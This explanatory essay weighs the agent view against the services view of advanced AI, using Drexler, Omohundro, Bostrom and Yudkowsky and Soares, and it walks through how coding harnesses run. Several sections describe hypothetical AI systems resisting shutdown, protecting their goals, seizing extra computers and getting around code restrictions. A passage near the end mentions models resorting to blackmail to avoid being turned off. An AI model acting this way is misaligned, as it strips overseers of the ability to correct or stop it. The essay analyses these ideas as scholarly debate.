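# Will advanced AI be individual, persistent agents or coordinated, on-demand services?

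## What the question is and how present AI systems run

People who study the future of AI disagree about what form highly capable AI will take. On the agent view, it will consist of individual systems that learn as they act, modify themselves, exist continuously and pursue goals about the state of the world. On the services view, it will consist of coordinated systems that perform bounded tasks on demand, while a separate research and development process builds and improves them. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the fullest version of the services view, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The disagreement matters because many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume an individual system with lasting goals, and they may not apply to a collection of systems that translate, plan or write code and stop when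 the task is done.

### Five properties

Drexler listed five assumptions that he found common, though far from universal, in studies of advanced AI, and he thought they resembled ideas from biology. An animal is a single organism that learns from its own experience and must stay alive between tasks. Engineers don't face these constraints, so the view of AI as individual agents and the view of AI as services differ on each assumption.

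| Property | Agent view | Services view | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | One system, whose parts all serve one set of goals | Many components, which clients can call separately or set to criticise each other | Whether a user can consult, replace or stop one part while the others carry on independently |
| Learning in use | The system's own work makes lasting changes in what it knows or can do | Developers pool data from many copies, train a new version and distribute it | Whether a copy that has done a hundred tasks does better on the next one than a fresh copy |
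| Self-modification | The system changes its own code, goals or weights (the numbers that training produced) | Development services build a successor, and the working system stays as it was on release | Whether code, goals or weights differ before and after the work, and what changed them |
| Continuous existence | One system, with its own state and history, runs on from task to task | A copy starts on request and ends with the task | Whether erasing everything stored between two tasks changes how the second one goes |
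| World-directed goals | Goals about the state of the world that outlast any assignment | Goals limited to the task, with bounds on time, resources and scope | Whether work towards the result goes on after the task ends or its owner cancels it |

Some of these checks are hard to apply. Whether a system modifies itself depends on where one draws its boundary. Drexler observed that if a process writes improved code that automatically replaces the old version, it may be natural to speak of self-modification, provided one regards the process as internal to the system. If one regards the process as external, the same events are ordinary development. World-directed goals are hard to check because a system with a lasting goal and a system with only an assignment may behave identically while the assignment runs. The difference would show when the task ends, when someone cancels it, or when the system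 can get resources outside the task.

A system can also have some of these properties without the others. A script that checks every minute whether a web server is up may run for ten years and learn nothing. A route planner searches for the best route and then stops, so it plans without having a goal that lasts beyond the query. Competence doesn't require learning. Drexler's example is a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or brain injury; people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. A long-term goal doesn't strictly need a long-running system, since a series of short runs could pursue one project for years if each began by reading notes from the last. Evidence about one property is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence about the others, though defenders of the agent view argue that some of the properties tend to lead to the rest.

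### How a present system fixes a bug

Suppose a programmer finds that an online shop adds sales tax twice and asks a coding system to fix it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner workings of one such system, OpenAI's Codex, in enough detail to follow the request from beginning to end.

Before the request arrives, there is only an AI model, a trained neural network whose weights determine how it responds. Answering a request does not change the weights, so a fix that the system finds on Monday is not stored in them on Tuesday, and many other programmers can use the same weights at the same time. The model alone neither learns from use nor modifies itself.

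The programmer's sentence goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the AI model. In Codex, the harness is a program on the programmer's computer. It assembles the context, the only information the AI model has besides its weights: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools (for running commands, updating a plan and searching the web), a statement of which folders the system may write to, the current folder, and finally the sentence about the tax. The harness sends the context to OpenAI's servers, which convert it into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text. An instance, one running copy of the AI model with its own context, then produces new tokens in response.

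The output is either a message for the programmer or a request for a tool call, such as listing every file that mentions tax. The AI model cannot open a file itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The next output may be a request to change one line of code or run the shop's tests. A single turn could involve hundreds of such calls.

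Even within this one run, continuity comes from the harness. Codex's requests are stateless, which means that each one carries the entire history instead of relying on a record of earlier requests. OpenAI's interface also allows a request to point back to an earlier response, but Bolin explained that Codex doesn't use this option, partly because some customers don't allow OpenAI to retain their data. The total amount of data Codex sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, although the servers can reuse earlier computation for the part that repeats. The fortieth request is part of the same run as the first because of a list of text on the programmer's machine. Someone could copy the list and start two instances with the same past, and harness makers treat this as routine. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of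 eleven coding harnesses, mentions resuming and forking a session among the functions that several parts of a harness share.

The list cannot grow without limit, because every AI model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for a request and its answer combined. When the list passes a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list that represents what has happened so far. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five harnesses, and all of them do some form of compaction.

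The run ends when the AI model produces a message instead of a tool call, such as a report that the tax now appears once and the tests pass. The harness displays the message, and nothing more happens until the programmer types again. The goal in this example was task-directed. The context supplied it, and no process pursued it after the loop stopped.

That doesn't settle whether training left some broader disposition in the weights. Every instance runs on the same weights, so such a disposition would reappear in each new run, even without memory. The design of the harness is no evidence either way, so answering the question requires studying the model's behavior or its internal workings.

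### What the harness can add

Harnesses differ in what they save from the run besides the corrected code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a prototype that begins every execution with an empty memory. Its designers note that saving the memory to disk would let it resume interrupted tasks. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) sorts coding systems by what they keep. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover write logs but don't use them in later runs. Cline and Gemini CLI store rules in text files, Codex extracts and merges memories from past sessions, and OpenCode saves every message and tool output in a database. A harness that keeps such memory can place it in the opening instructions of the next run, a practice that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) treats as standard in the mainstream harnesses.

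If the harness has stored a note on which file calculates the tax, the next instance will probably find a related bug faster than a fresh copy without it would. By the check in the table, the AI model and harness together have learned in use, but the model alone has not. People sometimes disagree about whether present systems learn only because some mean the model alone and others mean the model with its harness.

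Present AI agents have no continuity between sessions by default. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a method for long projects, it wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Keeping a single run going also takes engineering. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* criticises an older arrangement in which a run ended whenever its container, the isolated environment where the code executes, stopped. Anthropic's replacement keeps a log of every model call, tool call and result outside the container, and can reconstruct a whole run from it.

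The tax bug needed only one instance. For larger jobs, many harnesses can start more instances and divide the work among them, forming a compound system. Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses range from Aider, which runs a single agent by design, to Claude Code, whose sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own. Their account of Claude Code relies on a circulated snapshot of its source code. They also describe Omnigent, a program that coordinates eleven companies' harnesses. Individuality therefore depends partly on how a system is set up. We can't tell from a diagram of such a system whether its parts would in practice serve one set of goals.

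Harnesses supply self-modification less than they supply the other properties, but Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, is a borderline case. It writes some of its own "skills", which are files of instructions that extend what it can do. This leaves the weights unchanged, but self-modification also includes changes to a system's code and goals, and writing instructions for its own later runs is at least close to counting.

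A harness doesn't need much code. The smallest one in the study by Barbaste and colleagues has about 100 lines, and its developers report results on a standard set of programming problems in the same range as those of far larger systems, though with different AI models and at different dates. The division of labour between model and harness also changes as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says harnesses contain many assumptions about what an AI model can't do alone, and warns that these become outdated. Its example is a routine for resetting the context, which engineers added because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end work too early as it neared its context limit.

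### Tool, agent and service

The system that fixed the tax bug is an agent by the definition that started this dispute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend the institute, which focused on the dangers of AI. He understood the institute to be arguing that a future AI would probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to outcomes, and would reshape the world to raise the score. He objected that software need not work this way. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The tool then presents the calculation to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. Eliezer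 Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he recast Karnofsky's proposal as one for "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

Drexler shifted attention from the single program to the whole process that produces and coordinates programs. In a talk, Drexler (2018) described services as tasks done in bounded time with bounded resources, and he accepted that many services are agents, including self-driving cars. In his account, AI development produces agents but doesn't revolve around them. Codex is an agent by Karnofsky's test because it executes its plans, and it is also a service by Drexler's definition because it does a bounded job on request and then stops. Engineers use "agent" in a third sense, to mean an AI model plus a harness. Readers can therefore infer very little about the five properties from whether a product is called an agent.

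### Four kinds of claim

A claim such as "advanced AI will be an agent" can mean at least four things, and different evidence is relevant to each. Karnofsky's post touches on all of them.

The claim that advanced AI will be an agent can mean that it *must* be one, because nothing else could reach that level. One workable design for an advanced AI that isn't an agent would refute this. Karnofsky denied that advanced AI must be an agent, but granted that some ways of building it, such as copying and enhancing a human mind, might not allow it to be a tool instead.

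It can also be a claim about *defaults*, meaning what the usual methods produce when nobody makes a special effort to add or prevent a property. Karnofsky thought people should picture AI as a tool by default, because practically all software to date could run as one. The tax example is also evidence about defaults, and it holds only as long as current methods stay in use.

A property that is neither necessary nor present by default may still spread because people benefit from building it. Karnofsky considered the argument that teams would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that, even if so, a programmer in that much of a hurry would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, so the sensible precaution would instead be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

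The last question is what people *should* build, which depends on a judgement of the risks and benefits as well as on the facts. Karnofsky held that a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful. Drexler was open that his services model both describes how AI development works and recommends keeping to that pattern. He called this match fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the way development is already going. But the match also makes it easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the other. Services could be common without being safe, and companies might abandon them even if they are safe. Likewise, proving that agents would be dangerous doesn't show that anyone will build them.

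The answers can differ widely for a single property, such as continuous existence. The repair of the tax bug suggests that useful programming work doesn't require continuous existence, and the AI model doesn't have it by default. Yet several companies have put work into building stored memories and durable sessions into their harnesses, which is evidence about what people choose.

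## The case for individual agents with goals of their own

People who hold the agent view can accept the description of how Codex fixes a tax bug, because their claim is about harder work. They argue that a system that could run a research programme for years would have to behave as though it had goals, and that a system with goals would have reasons to keep itself running and to improve itself. The argument took nearly sixty years to reach this form, and later versions try to supply steps that are missing from the early ones.

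### The self-improving machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, called the result an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

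Good's argument requires only a machine that can design other machines, although people often remember it as one that rewrites itself. It could produce designs on request for engineers to build, and have no goal beyond the request. Good did expect the machine to need memory and some physical embodiment of meaning, though, and much of his paper is about how brains store both.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) brought goals into the argument for individual agents. In his *AGI-08 Talk* on the paper that year, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. This definition applied whatever the goal was and however engineers had built the system.

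If the robot can foresee, at least roughly, how its actions affect its own future, it has a strong reason to change its own software, because better algorithms would help it in every later game. But a change that subtly altered its goal would make every later game worse by its present standard. It therefore has reasons to study its own workings first, to state its goal explicitly and to protect that goal from then on. It would also try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. More computers and energy would help its chess too, so it would break into other machines and take what it could use. Omohundro also expected such systems to move towards acting as rational economic agents, based on an argument from economics about consistent preferences.

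He doubted that barriers would help. If engineers denied the robot access to its own code, it would treat the restriction as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the computations it couldn't do itself, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and modify only that layer.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. This is a claim about defaults, as the previous section used the term. He also allowed exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its goals and reveal this to a rival, because a believable threat deters attack.

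Chess programs have outplayed every human for about twenty years without showing any of these drives. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because those programs search only through board positions, which don't include being switched off. But it does show how much his conclusion depends on his definition. He defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world, then said that almost every sufficiently powerful system would develop the drives. He gave little reason to think that a highly capable system must be of that kind.

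Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the drives as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that most final goals give an agent reasons to survive, gain resources and keep its goals unchanged. The book also defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are true, greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a system safe, and even a harmless-sounding goal can give it reasons to resist correction. Researchers disagree about when convergence holds.

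Bostrom also considered the proposal to build tools instead of agents. He pointed out that software which solves very hard problems by searching for solutions may need to manage the search intelligently, which can include planning it. The software might then start to resemble an agent even though nobody designed it as one. This is one of many considerations in his book, but later defenders of the agent view have made the argument that capability leads to agency central to their case.

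### From hard tasks to wanting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its long online supplement. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name. Soares had already published the central step in 2023. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* responded to people who observed that large language models didn't seem to want anything and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He considered their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks to be more or less the same fact.

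Soares meant "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which leaves feelings and inner mechanisms aside. In this sense, an AI system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, they would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Wanting also comes in degrees. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants something in a very narrow domain, because it steers the board towards checkmate.

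A long task takes place in a large, only partly visible world, where surprises will upset any plan. A system that reliably reaches difficult targets must therefore return to them after each setback instead of drifting towards new ones, and that is what wanting means here. Soares admitted that the connection seemed almost tautological to him. That makes it hard to deny, but we can infer little from it about which part of a system does the returning, or for how long.

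The supplement's *The Road to Wanting* describes how such behaviour could develop by degrees. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre observed something similar in a digger wasp, which drags a cricket to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported that this happened forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp behaved as though it had learned from failure, though they concede that no one can read its neurons and that slightly less rigid rules might explain the difference.

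They compare this to two ways of driving. A driver who has memorised a list of turns can make one journey, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan journeys between places that are new to her. In their account, a system performs better as it moves from the list towards the map, predicting the results of its actions and searching for actions that lead to the results it favours. They argue that even small steps in this direction help, because otherwise mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's.

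Animals evolved desires without anyone intending it, because those that steered flexibly were better at surviving and reproducing. Training an AI model likewise strengthens whatever improves its score. If steering past obstacles improves the score on hard tasks, training will strengthen it, whether or not the developers intended that. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to AI models that learn only to predict text, suggesting in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* that predicting a complicated world probably takes internal parts that steer, for example by directing attention to the most relevant part of the problem.

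*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* does not claim to know how hard a task must be before this argument applies. It suggests that a cure for Alzheimer's disease might turn out to be a simple drug that an AI system could find by good intuition. It considers a cure for cancer more likely to need a system that plans and persists, and a cure for ageing more likely still. The argument therefore allows for very useful systems with few goals of their own, but it holds that such systems will not solve the hardest problems and that companies will still pursue those problems.

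Companies are also building agents deliberately. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Steven Byrnes, in a review posted beneath Soares's essay, thought this was the essay's main insight. People worried about AI risk are relieved that AI models don't pursue long-term goals on their own, while investors who want AI that can found and run a company see the same fact as a defect to fix. The more the investors succeed in fixing it, the less reason the others have for relief. The writer Gwern Branwen has argued on similar economic grounds that agents will displace tools.

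Soares's claim has also become easier to test than it was in 2023. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that an AI model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as far as METR's tasks can measure. If Soares is right, recent systems should show clearly more wanting than the ones he wrote about, and researchers can look for it in behavioural experiments.

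### Planning for an outcome without pursuing it

Commenters on Soares's essay thought that a highly capable system could still work like a route planner. It might be excellent at answering "which action would best bring about X?" without wanting X. If it answers just as well when asked about Y, it has a general skill at predicting consequences, and whoever writes the question controls the target. Arguments about catastrophic risk depend on the system having a want that people can't redirect with a new prompt. The commenters therefore suspected that the argument used "want" in two senses. It may be true by definition that a system which completes a long task wanted to complete it, but it doesn't follow that the system will undermine the tests and safety measures of the people who set the task.

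Soares had answered part of this in an earlier discussion, arguing that no one can write out the whole plan for a hard problem in advance. A complete plan for a biologist's research would have to cover what to do after every possible result of the first experiment, then after every possible result of each follow-up, and would quickly become too large to store. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink the subject, so the planner would have to do that rethinking for thousands of results that never occur. It takes far less work to send a reasoner who can digest the results that do occur. Even chess is too complex for a program to state all its moves before the game begins.

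An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can then give few useful answers. It may report that it found no plan or ran out of memory. It may produce a plan to run a reasoner in real time, in which case people have to make that reasoner safe. Or it may request every new observation and return one action at a time. People usually cannot judge such an action by itself, and Soares thought that calling the system an oracle would give them false comfort, since it would be choosing the actions.

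The objectors saw no difficulty in asking a system again at every step. A system that gives a good answer each time may be aiming only at a good answer. They imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI system's work and rates how promising it looks. Training on those ratings would reward actions that seem sensible to the reviewer but wouldn't directly reward the final outcome, so it seems less likely to produce a system that wants the outcome. Such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but it was unclear how much worse, and training on results that take months to arrive is very expensive.

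Soares is right that a long project needs something that keeps steering, not just a complete plan handed over in advance. But an AI model, its harness and a human reviewer could do the steering together, and their target could be a line of text that anyone with access can edit. By Soares's definition, the coding system in the previous section wanted the shop's tests to pass, because it would have tried another change if they had failed, but it stopped wanting this when the run ended. One of Soares's defenders in the discussion granted that a system that wanted only what it was prompted to want would be very safe. He maintained that this would still count as wanting, and that whether people could see and control what future systems want was a separate question.

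### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that separate question by arguing that training produces wants without determining which ones. Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants and could have produced a single overriding desire for descendants, but it produced separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and admiring friends. In the conditions of the time, those desires led to descendants well enough. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes, but humans later invented birth control and used it to have fewer children.

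The supplement argues that AI training has the same weakness. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, human ratings don't distinguish between the goal of being helpful and the goal of being called helpful, because both predict the same ratings. The authors guess that present AI models have many shallow impulses, somewhat like a squirrel's, and that later systems will inherit a tangle of them. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* adds that odd drives with little effect under familiar conditions are likely to become prominent under new ones, as odd human food preferences did once people could eat almost anything.

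*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* illustrates how this might look with Sable, a fictional AI in the book. Training left Sable with tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, probe the boundaries of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. These tendencies would help with the mathematics problems it works on, but they aren't specific to mathematics, so they could continue after the problems are solved.

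This argument reaches the same conclusion as Omohundro's. If a system has become very good at getting past obstacles and is pursuing something its developers didn't intend, they may try to shut it down. Soares wrote that, to the system, this is another obstacle. The system also has reasons to acquire more knowledge, more resources and better tools, because these help with nearly any goal.

This argument relies heavily on an imperfect comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't inspect a hominid's desires or correct them before they did harm, whereas developers can test an AI model and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that more training doesn't help if the wanted and unwanted targets lead to the same behaviour in every test. That is a serious difficulty, but it depends on how well developers can design tests that distinguish the two targets, or find the difference by looking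 inside the model.

Byrnes accepted most of Soares's premises but saw three ways to avoid the conclusion. An AI system might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people do, and the desire for integrity could win when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the project might be structured so that it doesn't extend to deceiving or resisting its developers in new situations. Or people might decline to build systems that carry out long projects without them, despite the economic pressure. He expected many difficulties with each, but complained that Soares's essay discussed none of them.

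### Many copies, one agent

The main defenders of the agent view never required an individual agent to be one enormous computer. Omohundro's chess robot copies itself onto other machines and delegates work to proxies. He also discussed collective agents made of many components, which can behave irrationally as a whole when two locally rational parts conflict. Since he expected a self-improving system to look for its own irrationalities and remove those it could with reasonable effort, he had reason to think such a collective would become more unified over time.

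Bostrom observed that a software agent able to duplicate itself has little reason to value any particular copy, since another copy with the same goals will do as well. It has more reason to preserve its goals than the machine it runs on. He also noted that a firm's employees have interests of their own, which create conflicts that are costly to manage, whereas the modules of a large AI system need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also divides its efforts among many "thought-threads".

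The agent view is therefore compatible with companies running an AI model as thousands of separate instances. Holders of the view will count the instances as one agent if they serve the same goals, but identical code doesn't guarantee that they do. Two copies of a chess robot are rivals if each has the goal of winning the games itself. If their goal is instead for games to be won, by any machine, they can share the work, and either can accept its own shutdown if the other carries on.

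### Which properties the argument needs

These authors use some of the five properties as premises, argue for others, and include the rest only because they imagined advanced AI that way.

| Author | Needs | Concludes | Assumes without needing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None of the five, only great skill at designing machines | Each machine can design a better successor | That the designer is a single machine |
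| Omohundro | A world-directed goal, which all parts of the system serve | The system will modify itself, protect its goals and avoid shutdown | That it learns in use, and that it improves its own code instead of building a successor |
| Bostrom | World-directed goals, which all parts of the system serve | The system has reasons to preserve its goals and improve its abilities | That any one copy exists continuously |
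| Yudkowsky and Soares | Goals that outlast the assigned task, and an ability to adapt while working | The system will resist shutdown and seek knowledge and resources | That what it learns changes its weights, since stored notes could serve |

These arguments give the least support to learning during use. The wasp that stopped inspecting its burrow had to adapt during one task, and an AI instance can do that using its context, without any lasting change. Continuous existence mostly follows from having a lasting goal, because a system with such a goal has reasons to make sure that something keeps pursuing it, though not necessarily in a single long run.

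Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all need the premise that advanced AI will have goals about the world. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly start from an agent that already has such goals, while Yudkowsky and Soares try to show where they would come from. Their best-supported step is that an AI able to complete long tasks must steer persistently toward a target, but this only supports a target that lasts as long as the task. For a goal that outlasts the task, they also need the claim that training gives the AI drives of its own. When Soares introduced that claim in 2023, he said he was offering even less argument for it than for the claim about long tasks.

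## The case for coordinated services

Drexler's services view is largely a reply to the premise that advanced AI will have lasting goals of its own. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving agent. But he thought people could reach very high capability without such agents, and that by the time anyone could build one, it would add little.

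### General intelligence as a way of making services

On the agent view, general intelligence belongs to a single system that can take on any problem. Drexler placed it instead in the capacity to develop and coordinate any service people ask for. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. A general agent would study the scans and learn to read them. In Drexler's picture, the request goes to a set of development services. Some clarify with the hospital what it wants, others propose, build and test a scan reader, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. The hospital ends up with a narrow program. If the development services can do this for any request, together they are as general as the agent, although no single service needs to be.

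*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides by Drexler (2019), presents the argument as a few questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development. They perform tasks, and in time they will be able to perform all the tasks that people do. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI will automate it too, and the technology will then speed up its own improvement. This leads to services of every kind, including the service of making new ones. Drexler therefore said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument is bolder than some summaries suggest. Drexler's report treats nearly complete automation of AI research as the natural result of progress in AI, whereas Slate Star Codex presented full automation as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice.

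The report separates developing AI systems from using them. A service that designs aircraft parts does not need to be able to develop AI. Its developers can use far more computing power to build it than any customer would use to run it, and they can pool what many copies encounter. Drexler thought the most important advantage might be testing. If stable systems build other stable systems, customers receive the version that passed the tests, while a system that rewrites itself in use may no longer match the version that was tested. But even a model with fixed weights can do something unexpected in a situation that no tester thought of.

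Drexler regarded agents as products, which people can order from the development services like anything else. He thought a self-transforming general agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer nothing valuable that they didn't already provide. Part of his reasoning was that such an agent would have to combine in one system all the functions that services divide among many, and that combining them wouldn't remove the complexity.

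### A translator with superhuman knowledge

Drexler's main example of a safe but extremely capable service is language translation. A translator receives a text, produces a translation and is finished. It translates better if it knows more, because a joke may depend on psychology and a technical manual on chemistry or engineering. The best possible translator might therefore know more about the world than any person does, including how people deceive each other and gain power. On the agent view, the worry is that a system with this much knowledge would start to use it for its own purposes.

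Drexler argued that if developers reward a translation system for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something other than the text reduces its efficiency. A system that also used computation to work out how to obtain more computers or influence its readers would translate more slowly, so optimisation would tend to remove that behaviour. The same reasoning applies to building the translation system, which is also a bounded task that developers can optimise for quality and efficiency.

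He also used one of Bostrom's premises to support his argument. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one document quickly and cheaply. A system with that goal has no use for survival or extra resources once the document is done.

The translation example does show that a system can have broad knowledge without behaving strategically. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that predicting text takes internal parts that steer, but that steering can consist of directing attention to a difficult clause and end with the sentence. The argument about efficiency is weaker, because real training removes only the waste that affects the score. A disposition that stays inactive on ordinary documents would use almost no computation, so there would be little pressure to remove it. Translation is also an unusually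 favourable case, because the whole job lies between one input and one output, and nothing happens in between to disrupt it. Many of the tasks people most want advanced AI to do lack these features.

### What evolution selects and what training selects

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that AI systems will develop drives like those of animals. It starts from the principle that whatever does the selecting determines what exists. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every animal alive today descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation was a precondition for all its other traits. Animals have their mental abilities because those abilities supported behaviour that helped them survive and reproduce.

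Training selects an AI model's weights by adjusting them to reduce errors at tasks such as predicting text or following instructions. Developers also choose among network designs, training methods and datasets, based on how well the resulting systems perform. No one scores a system on whether it keeps itself in existence. Unlike an organism that fails to reproduce, a useless intermediate version of a model still contributes to later versions, because the next adjustment starts from it. Research groups can also copy each other's inventions, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds.

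Drexler concluded that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry drew on Drexler and went further, writing that these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything.

Drexler's own position allows for more than that. In a footnote he distinguished two kinds of agency. Animals have foundational agency, in which drives to survive and reproduce organise every other feature. Contingent agency is goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular conditions, such as training in which a system learns by acting in an environment, imitation of people, designs that keep a goal active over time, and economic pressure on AI systems and the companies around them. People can address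 contingent agency by changing these conditions through different training, limits on design, or governance. A foundational drive would be much harder to counter because it would be part of the system's basic organisation. In a later essay Drexler acknowledged that the title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* leaves out important qualifiers.

The complication he stressed most was that language models imitate people. They learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who value their own lives, seek power and resources, and pursue long-term goals. The models learn to reproduce how these people think, and the right context can bring that thinking out.

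### Drives that selection did not put there

The selection argument is a good reply to the idea that intelligence by itself brings an animal's will to live, but the main defenders of the agent view don't rely on that idea. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off because it couldn't play chess if it were off, even if its predecessors had never been selected for survival. Drexler saw this and replied that such reasoning applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. He was right, but the dispute is then about whether training produces final goals, and showing that training doesn't select for survival doesn't settle that.

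Training on long tasks can strengthen persistence that nobody set out to reward, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued. In a programming task that lasts several hours, for example, attempts that restart a crashed program or find another route when a server refuses a connection will score higher than attempts that stop at the first error.

Drexler replies that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and use it to change the system's weights, which strengthens the behaviour that earned it. The system doesn't collect rewards and try to maximise the total. This seems to describe correctly what training rewards, but it doesn't tell us how the trained system will behave in situations that training never covered, such as a person trying to end the task early.

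Both sides can accept a narrower version of the claim that language models don't want things. In this version, which appears in the discussion around *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the models don't seem to have preferences about the training objective, or preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or harness is designed to give them some. Someone who expects agents can agree that this describes present models and still expect it to change as developers train for longer tasks.

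Imitation of human writing is a bigger problem for Drexler, because it can give AI systems drives that selection for usefulness would never have produced. He compared AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred for work, docility or milk, leaving them somewhat less able to live in the wild. The comparison also helps his critics, because breeders started with wild animals, and dogs still get hungry and run from danger. Developers start with human writing, and they may likewise be modifying drives already present in it.

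*The open agency model* (Drexler, 2023) notes that characters simulated by language models had threatened people they took for enemies, and had talked of conquering the world after reading stories about AI against humanity. A model might resist being shut down because characters in its training data do, even if it has no final goal that makes survival useful. Drexler concluded the same year that language models could attempt the worst kinds of agent behaviour whether or not a rational agent would have reason to. He had argued against instrumental convergence on the grounds that it applies only to systems with final goals, but that argument doesn't rule out the same behaviour learned by imitation.

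Drexler maintained that imitated patterns depend on context and that developers can modify them more easily than they could modify foundational drives. He may be right, but he cited no experiment to show it and left a fuller treatment of imitation for later work. John Clark, replying on a mailing list, was surprised that Drexler still made the argument when AI models had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. Those cases don't refute Drexler, since he could class them as contingent agency. But that classification is reassuring only if people can avoid the conditions that cause the danger. Developers now ordinarily build these systems by training them on human writing and on long tasks, so agency that is contingent in Drexler's sense could still be the default.

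### A Moon landing without a single agent

Even if individual AI models have no lasting goals, something has to keep a large project on course for years. Like Soares, Drexler expected plans to need constant revision, but he assigned that work to an organisation. He divided the work into planning, choice, execution and assessment, and observed that people already run big projects this way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on his recent essays, gives the example of spacecraft that reach the Moon although no one person understands everything about them and no unified agent controls the whole project.

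Suppose a space agency wants to put a scientific instrument on the Moon and assigns much of the work to AI. During planning, several AI models receive the goal and the budget and propose competing missions. One mission might use a single large rocket, and another two smaller craft that meet in orbit. Other AI models look for flaws in the proposals. Each proposal is only a document, and the agency will throw most of them away.

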